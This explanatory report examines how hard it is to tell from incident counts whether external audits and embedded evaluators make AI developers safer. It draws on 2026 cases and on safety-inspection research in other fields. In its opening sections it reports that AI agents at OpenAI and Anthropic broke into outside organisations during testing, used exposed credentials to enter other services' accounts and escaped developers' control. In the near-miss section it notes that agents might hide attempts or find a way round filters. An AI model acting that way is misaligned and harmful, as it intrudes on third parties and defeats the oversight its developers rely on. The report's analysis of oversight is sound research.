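Before 23 July, Anthropic had no record of three breaches by its AI models because it had not searched for them. It began to review its evaluation transcripts that day, after learning of OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest had happened at least 12 weeks before. The review covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic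 might have gone longer without searching if OpenAI had not made its disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other developers to carry out similar reviews. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR.

The Hugging Face attack was discovered faster, largely because the victim found it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dated an internal alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. It has also admitted that it was not monitoring its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

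OpenAI has kept finding more cases as it has searched further. On 28 July it described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. By 2 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it was still searching through roughly 50 petabytes of data. Most of the increase is probably due to the search rather than a sudden change in the agents' behaviour.

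The largest figure comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, which alleges that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified.

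Adding these figures together or comparing them directly would be misleading, because a loss of control may affect no outside organisation or several, and an organisation on OpenAI's list may have suffered anything from a trivial intrusion to a real breach. The state also alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), it accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate monitoring. If the monitoring was inadequate, even a complete list of the incidents OpenAI knows about would leave some out.

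Late discovery can mislead anyone who judges an audit by comparing the months before it with the months after. On 20 July, the April and June breaches were not yet public, so of these cases a count would have included only the July attack. The most recent months usually look safer than they were, because investigators have had less time to search them. If an audit began in September, a year-end comparison of summer and autumn could make it appear to have worked even if it had changed nothing. A fairer comparison would allow the same time for late discoveries in both periods, or use the same method to search the logs of both.

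### What five clean years can rule out

Even a perfect record of rare events contains little information. Suppose that every incident comes to light and that incidents happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. The number in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If the rate is λ incidents a year, the chance of having none in T years is

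*P(no incidents) = e^(−λT)*

where e is about 2.718. The imagined developer has a rate of 0.2 a year, so over five years it can expect one incident, and its chance of having none is e^(−1), or 37%. If an annual audit lowered the rate to 0.152, the chance of five clean years would be 47%. A developer with 60 hidden faults instead of 20 would have 0.6 incidents a year, and it would still have a 5% chance of a clean record.

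The same equation can show how high a rate is compatible with a clean record. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would have given the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test is the one for which

*e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 ÷ T*

This is the rule of three. After five clean years, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 a year, three times the imagined developer's rate. Lowering that limit to 0.2 would take 15 clean years, and lowering it to 0.152 would take almost 20.

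The limit is the top of the plausible range, and the true rate is probably lower. But the limit is higher if some incidents go unrecorded. If only 30% of incidents are recorded, as in the example without audits, five years with nothing recorded are compatible with up to 3 ÷ (0.3 × 5) = 2 serious incidents a year.

A constant rate is also a generous assumption for AI developers, whose systems change much faster than a refinery does. If a developer first gave its agents wide access to the internet in the fifth year, the previous four years are weak evidence about the agents. Using only the last year's record, the limit is 3 incidents a year.

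### How many years a comparison would take

Researchers who want to know whether audits reduce harm could compare a group of developers that have audits with a group that do not. Suppose the two groups are otherwise alike, which is difficult to arrange. The number of organisation-years that each group needs is approximately

*T = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²*

Here λ₁ is the yearly rate of incidents without audits and λ₂ is the rate with them. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The squared sum, (z₁ + z₂)², is about 7.85.

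The formula follows from the fact that the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. A rate λ estimated from T organisation-years therefore has a variance of λ ÷ T, and the difference between the two groups' rates has a variance of (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ T. The square root of that variance is the standard error of the difference. To have the chosen power, the study needs a true difference at least 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for T gives the formula.

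If audits halve the rate from 0.2 to 0.1, each group needs 7.85 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01, or about 235 organisation-years. If they lower it from 0.2 to 0.152, as the imagined developer's audit does, each group needs 7.85 × 0.352 ÷ 0.0023, or about 1,200 organisation-years.

| Fall in serious incidents a year | Organisation-years per group | Duration with five developers per group | Incidents expected in both groups together |
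|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 235 | 47 years | About 70 |
| 0.2 to 0.152 | 1,200 | 240 years | About 420 |

If only 30% of incidents in each group were recorded, the two studies would take even longer, about 157 and 800 years. If the audits also changed the share of incidents recorded, the results would be biased. Running the studies longer would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

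A realistic study would be much smaller. With five developers in each group for five years, the expected number of incidents would be 5 without audits and 3.8 with them. The study would have less than a 10% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even though audits in this example prevent almost a quarter of all serious incidents. There would also be a 28% chance that the audited developers had more incidents than the others.

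The last column of the table shows why the numbers are so large. The power of such a study depends on the number of incidents, and organisations that are already safe have few. This makes an audit's effect hardest to measure at the organisations where the case for skipping it looks strongest. Among developers with ten times the incident rate, a study of an audit that prevented the same proportion of incidents would need only a tenth of the organisation-years.

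### What near-misses, pooling and priors can repair

Researchers can get larger numbers by counting near-misses, which are events that a safeguard stopped before they became serious incidents. For example, a filter at an AI developer might block an agent's attempt to reach the internet from a closed test environment. Suppose there are 20 near-misses for every serious incident, and the audit reduces both by 24%. Near-misses then fall from 4 a year to 3.04, and the study needs 60 organisation-years per group instead of 1,200. With five developers per group, it takes 12 years instead of 240. If audits halved the near-miss rate, it would take less than two and a half years.

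This gain depends on choosing near-misses that share their causes with serious incidents, such as the vent releases at Texas City, unlike the injuries counted in its injury rate. The audit must also not change how likely a near-miss is to be recorded, which is hard because a good auditor encourages staff to report them. Automatic counts help because a developer could fix a definition before the audit and then run the same search on transcripts from before and after it, much as Anthropic searched its old evaluation runs. Staff would then have no influence on the count, but it could still miss attempts that a model had learnt to hide. The search also would not show whether blocked attempts fell because the agents behaved better or because they found a way round the filter.

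Pooling means combining data from many organisations or many years. With 20 developers in each group instead of five, the study of the imagined audit would still take 60 years, and a study of audits that halve the rate would take 12 years. To find 40 developers, researchers would probably have to include companies with models much less capable than frontier models. Audits may work differently at those companies, and companies may define incidents differently.

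Pooled incidents may also be less independent than the formula assumes. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations at a single testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three incidents with a shared cause provide less evidence than three with separate causes. If incidents always came in threes, the variance would triple, and the study would need about 3,600 organisation-years per group instead of 1,200. Pooling reduces random error but doesn't correct for incidents that every company misses.

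A third remedy is to begin with an estimate from other evidence, called a prior, and to revise it as the record grows. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision: multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have produced the observed record, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Take the earlier case in which the developer has a 4 in 5 chance of having 20 hidden faults and a 1 in 5 chance of having 60. After five clean years, the probability of 60 faults is

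*(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.37) ≈ 0.03*

A complete record would therefore be quite good evidence against the worse possibility, lowering its probability from 20% to 3%. If only 30% of incidents reach the record, the probability falls only to 12%. In both cases, the original 20% has to come from something other than the record, such as the kind of work the developer does, because otherwise the same clean years would be counted twice.

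The record is much weaker evidence about the audit than about the developer. Suppose someone gives equal odds to the annual audit lowering the rate of serious incidents from 0.2 to 0.152 a year and to it doing nothing. The chance of five years without a serious incident is 47% if the audit works and 37% if it doesn't, so even a complete record with no serious incidents raises their belief in the audit only from 50% to 56%. A sceptic who started at 10% would move to 12%, and an enthusiast who started at 90% would move to 92%, so the two would still disagree almost as much as before.

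## Why does comparing audited with unaudited organisations mislead?

A study with enough organisation-years would remove most of the effect of luck, but its result could still be wrong. The calculations so far assumed that the two groups of developers differ only in whether they were audited, which is rarely true of real groups. Organisations ask for audits, and regulators order them, for reasons connected with safety. Audits also change the behaviour of organisations before the auditor arrives, and of organisations the auditor never visits.

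### Safer organisations volunteer

If careful organisations are more willing to have an audit than careless ones, the audit will look more effective than it is. Suppose developers with 20 hidden faults volunteer and developers with 60 refuse. The audited developers would then have two-thirds fewer serious incidents, 0.2 a year against 0.6, even if the audit were useless. The imagined developer's audit, which prevents 24% of incidents, would seem to prevent 75%.

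For example, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a safety audit and keeps a register of airlines that have passed. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), airlines on the register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 2.55. Over the five years to 2025, the rates were 0.92 and 2.40. In its fact sheet on the audit, IATA (2026) cites the 2025 figures and says the audit is "demonstrated to improve safety performance".

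The rates would differ even if the audit changed nothing, because the two groups fly different aircraft. IATA notes that unregistered airlines mainly fly turboprops, which are smaller propeller aircraft. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 1.03 for jets. But IATA's totals for that year imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights and about 8.2 million flights by unregistered airlines, so turboprops made at most 45% of the unregistered airlines' flights. A share of one third for unregistered airlines and 3% for registered airlines would fit these totals. With those shares and no effect from the audit, unregistered airlines would have (⅓ × 4.08) + (⅔ × 1.03) = 2.05 accidents per million flights, and registered airlines would have 1.12. Aircraft type would then explain about 60% of the observed difference.

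Audits probably do not explain all of the difference in accident rates between audited and unaudited airlines. IATA's members, who must all be on the register of audited airlines, had fewer accidents per flight than the world average with jets (0.70) and with turboprops (1.08). But airlines also differ in where they fly. The accident rate in 2025 ranged from 0.16 per million flights for airlines based in North Asia to 7.86 for those based in Africa. Airport facilities contributed to 16% of all accidents (IATA, 2026), and auditing an airline does not improve those facilities. In the Asia-Pacific region, members had a higher rate than non-members, 1.08 against 0.50, though the region had only six accidents.

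Airlines enter the register only after they have cleared all the auditors' findings, as *IATA Operational Safety Audit* explains, so an airline that was audited but never fixed its problems counts as unregistered. The fixes airlines made to get onto the register may explain part of the difference in accident rates between registered and unregistered airlines. Another part comes only from sorting good airlines from bad ones, and the published rates do not separate the two effects.

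The choice of measure and year matters as well. IATA also publishes a fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. For unregistered airlines it was 0.00 per million flights in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025. On the 2024 figures alone, registered airlines would appear more dangerous than unregistered ones.

### Regulators go where they expect trouble

Regulators often send inspectors to the worst places, which makes inspections look useless or even harmful. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules. Many of its inspections follow a complaint, a tip from another agency or the media, or an accident that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. It plans others, often for a particular industry or hazard. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), a draft study by a Duke University economist, reports that in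 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they oversaw.

Suppose a regulator sends the imagined developer's auditor only to developers with 60 hidden faults. The audit lowers their rate from 0.6 serious incidents a year to 0.456. Unaudited developers, with 20 faults each, have 0.2 a year. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that audits more than double the number of incidents. Researchers can adjust for differences they have data on, but the regulator may have acted on a tip or a suspicion that isn't in any dataset. Choosing at random whom to audit avoids the problem, and some regulators have chosen workplaces this way.

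### Regression to the mean

Researchers can instead compare each organisation with its own past. That also misleads if the organisation's past is the reason for the audit.

Suppose 100 organisations all have the same rate of 0.2 serious incidents a year. Over five years they can expect 100 incidents in total, but by chance about 37 organisations will have none, 37 will have one and 26 will have two or more. The table shows what happens if someone picks organisations by their record and follows them for another five years.

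| Record in the first five years | Organisations | Average incidents in the first five years | Average in the next five, without audits | Average in the next five, with the imagined audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one incident | 63 | 1.58 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| At least two incidents | 26 | 2.39 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| No incidents | 37 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

The organisations with at least one incident had all 100 incidents between them, so their average is 100 ÷ 63.2 = 1.58. Nothing about them has changed, so in the next five years they can expect 1.0 each, like everyone else, which is a fall of 37% without any audit. This is regression to the mean, in which a group picked for an extreme result will usually have a less extreme one next time. The fall is bigger for more extreme groups, and reaches 58% for organisations with at least two incidents. If the regulator sent auditors to the 63 organisations,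 their average would fall by 52%, although the audit prevents only 24% of the incidents they would otherwise have.

For organisations picked because they look safe, the error goes the other way. The 37 with a clean record have no incidents in the first period, and in the second they average 1.0 without an audit or 0.76 with one. The audit prevents almost a quarter of their incidents, but their record still gets worse after it starts, so a manager who compared the two periods might well cancel it.

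In this example the organisations differ only in luck. If some are really more dangerous than others, the fall in incidents is smaller, because a bad record is partly a sign of real danger. Suppose four in five organisations have 0.2 incidents a year and one in five has 0.6. Those with at least one incident in five years average 2.01 incidents in that period and 1.55 in the next, a fall of 23%. This is still about as large as the real effect of the imagined audit. To remove the error, researchers would need to compare the audited organisations with others that had equally bad records and no audit.

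### Improvement before the visit

An organisation that expects an audit may start to improve before the auditor arrives, as the accounting teams in Aobdia and Petacchi's study did. If researchers start measuring only when the auditor arrives, they include this early improvement in the baseline and underestimate the auditor's effect.

Suppose the imagined developer learns in October that an auditor will come in January. Its staff search their systems harder than usual and fix 4 of the 20 hidden faults by the end of the year. The audit then removes 24% of the remaining 16, which leaves about 12. The expected rate of serious incidents falls from 0.2 a year to 0.16 before the visit and to about 0.122 after it. A comparison that starts in January would show a reduction of 0.038, about half the true figure of 0.078. The baseline should therefore be measured before the developer hears about the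 audit.

Preparation for an audit can also be temporary. Staff may put off other safety work to get ready, then relax once the auditor has gone. Comparing the weeks just before the visit with the weeks after it could then show conduct getting worse.

### Effects on organisations nobody audited

Rivals may read about an audit and correct the same problems in their own organisations. This spillover makes a comparison understate the audit's effect because the unaudited group improves too.

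The clearest evidence comes from a change in how OSHA publicised fines. In May 2009 the agency told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent these to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no chance to prepare. A workplace fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but OSHA was less likely to publicise the smaller fine. Near the cutoff, whether other employers in the area read about a violation was therefore almost a matter of chance. Economists call a comparison of cases just above and just below a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

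In *Regulation by Shaming*, the published version of the study, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to see how other employers reacted. He looked at workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of the fined one, using 9,761 inspections from the following three years. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. Because OSHA did not follow its rule strictly, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, which is a 73% fall from the usual 2.3.

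The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. Johnson also found a smaller effect, about 0.7 fewer violations, among all workplaces within 50 km. Other research has found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Employers who only read about a neighbour's fine may therefore have improved more than they would have after their own inspection. Johnson calculated that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. His 2017 draft gave a cautious figure of at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the method.

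Johnson could see violations only where OSHA had inspected. As Johnson explains in an appendix, a press release might lead the most dangerous workplaces to improve enough to avoid an accident and the inspection that would have followed. The workplaces OSHA still inspected would then be the safer ones, which would exaggerate the press release's effect. But fines fell by nearly as much in planned inspections, which accidents do not trigger, although that result was less certain.

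Employers improved only where unions were strong, which suggests that they feared how their workers would react. They may also have feared losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

Suppose a rival reads the audit report on the imagined developer and fixes 5 of its own 20 hidden faults. The rival's rate falls to 0.15 serious incidents a year, while the audited developer's falls to 0.152. Comparing the two would show no benefit from the audit, even though it prevents 0.098 incidents a year across both companies.

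Johnson's figures do not show how large such an effect would be in AI, because the press releases described serious violations and heavy fines, and a clean report would give rivals much less to act on. But AI developers do react to each other's bad news, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure.

Deterrence also affects organisations that nobody audits, so comparing them with audited ones leaves out whatever the threat of an audit achieves at both. For the imagined developer, the comparison would measure the 0.048 incidents a year that repairs avoid but not the 0.05 that deterrence avoids. The airline figures have the same limitation because unregistered airlines are also under official oversight. IATA counts only flights by airlines that hold an operator's certificate from a national authority.

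### AI developers in 2026

These problems affect any attempt to judge the new embedded evaluators by the incidents of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered to admit these evaluators, which might suggest that they are more careful than other developers, but they did so after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack to argue for this kind of access, because the problem arose long before there was a finished model to test. It is unclear whether the companies' volunteering or their bad recent record matters more.

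If the bad summer was partly bad luck, the following months would probably have been better even without evaluators. If it happened mainly because agents had become more capable, things could get worse despite good evaluators. Developers release new models every few months, so comparing the summer with the following spring would also mean comparing different models.

It is also hard to find a period without outside scrutiny to use as a baseline. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of the company's risk reports in the year before the embedded team arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI both had time to prepare, too. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators a month before it announced METR's access, and Altman made his promise almost three months before Transluce was due to start at OpenAI.

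Other developers are not a clean comparison group either. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the same White House accord, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating AI developers across the industry. There are also too few companies to compare. If two of the six signatories have embedded evaluators, they are one of 15 possible pairs. Even if evaluators had no effect and were assigned at random, those two companies would have a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7%, of having the two best records. The best possible result for the evaluators would therefore still miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

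Several other changes happened at the same time. OpenAI signed its agreements with assessors on the day California sued it, and Illinois had already passed its audit law. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in a wider call by AI companies to pace frontier development. If the companies do slow down, they may have fewer incidents for that reason alone.

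Staff's willingness to report problems may have changed too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI disputed this account. If Balesni is right, staff may report fewer problems even when just as many exist.

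The table lists claims that incident counts from 2026 cannot support, with other explanations that would fit the same numbers.

| Claim | Other explanations |
|---|---|
| Incidents fell after the evaluators arrived, so the evaluators made the company safer | A return to normal after a bad summer; slower development; the lawsuit; less reporting by staff; recent incidents not yet discovered |
| Recorded incidents rose after the evaluators arrived, so the evaluators failed | Wider searches of old logs; better reporting; more capable agents |
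| Companies with evaluators had fewer incidents than the others, so evaluators work | More careful companies volunteered; chance |
| Companies with and without evaluators did equally well, so evaluators add nothing | The others learnt from published findings or prepared for their own audits |
| The summer's incidents happened despite outside testing, so outside testing does not work | There might have been more incidents without it; most of the tests did not cover agents in training or internal use |

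A claim about a single fault needs less evidence. If METR reported that a monitor was skipping one type of log, and Anthropic's records showed that nobody there had known about it and that engineers fixed it the following week, METR could reasonably claim credit for the repair. The number of incidents the repair prevented would still be an estimate.

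## What have controlled studies of inspections and audits found in other fields?

Researchers in other fields have avoided many of these problems by studying inspections assigned by lottery. If a regulator draws lots to decide whom to inspect, the inspected and uninspected organisations will be alike on average, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the inspections. The best studies of this kind cover workplace safety and industrial pollution, while most studies of hospitals rely on weaker comparisons. None of the lotteries was held among organisations chosen for their good records, so any evidence they provide about safe organisations has to come from how the effects varied between organisations.

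### Lotteries among dangerous workplaces

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that had a random safety inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. If both figures are right, the average cost of an injury was also about 19% lower, which would mean that inspections did most to prevent severe injuries. The cost figure deserves less confidence than the injury figure, though, because a few very expensive injuries can change the total a great deal.

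OSHA, the federal regulator, ran a much larger lottery because it had too few inspectors. From 1999 to 2014 it had a programme for workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates in its survey on one list and the next 7,000 on another. If a local office could not visit every workplace on a list, it entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the workplaces that the software picked with those it did not pick.

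These workplaces were much less safe than average. Those on the worse list had 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer. The rate was 7.0 on the other list and averaged 2.3 among American private employers. The lotteries of 2001 to 2010 covered 16,141 cases, each one workplace on one year's list, and the software picked 6,977 of them.

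The researchers counted injuries serious enough to keep someone off work in the year of the lottery and the next four years. Workplaces not selected averaged about 4.6 a year. Those selected had 3.5% fewer, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a fall of about 7%.

An actual inspection had a larger effect than being assigned one by the lottery, because many workplaces did not get what it assigned them. In an online appendix, Johnson and colleagues show how many workplaces had received an inspection under the programme by the end of each year.

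| | Picked by the lottery | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the lottery | 18% | 0% |
| One year later | 73% | 6% |
| Two years later | 76% | 17% |
| Three years later | 78% | 24% |
| Four years later | 78% | 28% |

Over the five years, the share inspected differed between the two groups by an average of about 50 percentage points. The 3.5% difference in serious injuries therefore suggests that an inspection reduced them by roughly 7%. The researchers estimate a 9% reduction, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years.

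The result is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports the analysis that the researchers specified in advance for *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In that analysis, which covers one year less, injuries fell by 3% at workplaces the lottery picked and by 4% at those inspectors actually visited, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Arnold Ventures called the findings highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The 4% figure is deliberately cautious because it does not adjust for inspections in the comparison group.

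Even the cautious estimate would justify the programme. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs workers, employers and the rest of society a combined $53,529 in 2018 dollars. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and would have prevented about $43,000 of harm on the cautious estimate, or $128,000 on the published one. Neither estimate subtracts what employers spent on removing hazards.

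Employers reported the injuries themselves, and inspections may have led some of them to keep fuller records, which would hide part of any fall in injuries. When the researchers excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, the estimated fall grew from 3.5% to 4.0%. This is consistent with fuller reporting, although the change is small compared with the margin of error.

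### How much less an inspection adds where risk is lower

OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect by their past injury rates. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate the effect of choosing differently. One model predicted how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another predicted how many an inspection would prevent. Sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where they would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's method did. Sending them to the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have averted nearly as many.

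Inspections generally did more where there was more harm to prevent. Suppose that in the third of workplaces with the most expected injuries, an inspection prevents 4.8 injuries over five years, twice the overall average of 2.4. In the other two-thirds, it would then prevent an average of 1.2. An inspection there would be worth a quarter as much, but still far more than it cost OSHA.

Expected injuries differ from a bad safety record because the model predicted the number of injuries rather than the rate per worker, using the workplace's size as well as its history. A huge warehouse with a moderate injury rate can have more injuries to prevent than a small foundry with a very high one. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) adds that a workplace with a bad record may no longer be dangerous, and that inspections do not necessarily change the most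 at the worst workplaces.

A low injury rate can also be misleading, as it was at Texas City. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a University of Pennsylvania researcher argues that choosing firms to inspect by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow all the rules. It also misses firms whose rates are low because they report injuries poorly or because their hazards have not yet caused serious harm.

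The trial includes some evidence from the safer end of OSHA's lists. In 2008, for example, a workplace got onto the second list if it had at least 7 injuries of the broader kind per 100 workers, or at least 5 that led to days off. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above such cutoffs with those just below, and charted a drop in serious injuries at both the lower and higher cutoffs. But 7 injuries per 100 workers is three times the national average, so the comparison cannot show what an inspector would achieve at a workplace with an average or very low injury rate.

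The cutoffs also allowed a test of whether the threat of inspection made workplaces safer. Being just above a cutoff raised the chance of an inspection within about two years by about 30 percentage points. Among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries than those below it. In the most precise of three comparisons, those above had about 2% more injuries, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a fall of more than about 4% is unlikely.

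This is consistent with the evidence that publicity about fines improves conduct nearby. OSHA never told employers they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and it usually changed the cutoffs every year, so employers could hardly respond to the threat of inspection. AI developers know that an audit is coming, and often know the date, so deterrence could be much stronger for them.

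### Gujarat's pollution auditors

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested something closer to a third-party audit. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

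The researchers divided 473 factories at random. In the comparison group, 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways for two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work.
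- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically ten days after the original visit.
- In the second year, they paid between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories in the comparison group. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the factories were probably releasing. Auditors who wanted to pass a factory without attracting attention tended to report a figure just under the legal limit, a pattern that was especially clear for airborne particles.

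| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories in the reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat measurements in the comparison group were within the limits. Auditors there falsely reported another 29% as within the limits. The reform cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did not merely attract more honest firms.

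About six months after the last audit visits, factories in the reformed group polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), with a standard error of 0.10. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, on the edge of statistical significance, though they gave reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

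Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. In the cleaner three-quarters of the range, the estimated effect was close to zero, and the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to fear honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

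The trial compared honest auditors with compromised ones, so these figures do not measure the effect of auditing a factory. Both groups had to have audits, and about 70% of factories in each submitted reports, so the trial cannot show how much pollution there would have been without auditors. It also cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, although auditors in the reformed group reported markedly higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began.

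The Gujarat trial shows that an auditor can meet every formal requirement and still add almost no information. AI developers choose their evaluators, as the audited firms in Gujarat chose their auditors. Some evaluators refuse fees, but few outsiders could repeat their measurements the way colleges repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

### Hospitals that someone already inspects

Hospitals are a better guide to organisations with good standards, but the evidence from them is weaker. Flodgren and colleagues reviewed studies of external inspection for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. They found only two studies good enough to include, according to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (2015). One was a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals. The other tracked rates of MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, during a programme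 of infection inspections in Britain. Flodgren and colleagues could draw no firm conclusions. An earlier search by another group found 56 articles on accreditation, in which an outside body checks a hospital against its standards and certifies it. Most of the articles only reported whether staff, patients and others thought accreditation helped.

Later research has not settled the question. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a positive effect and five reported none. This count gives a small, biased comparison the same weight as a large, careful one. All the favourable results on deaths came from one American and one Danish scheme, and several of them compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly. Those comparisons show that the standards can pick out better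 hospitals, but the hospitals might have been just as good if nobody had checked.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison in the United States, with 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over. It compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. Healthcare Dive reports the main results for deaths and readmissions within 30 days.

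| | Accredited hospitals | Hospitals inspected by states |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not reach the study's preset significance threshold. It would still matter if accreditation caused it, because 0.4 percentage points is one death for every 250 patients. But hospitals were not randomly assigned to accreditation, so other differences between them could have produced the gap or hidden a larger one. Every hospital in the study also had some kind of outside inspection, so the study cannot show how inspection compares with none. A newer study, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026), has the same limitation because it compares two accrediting bodies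 across 1,043 hospitals.

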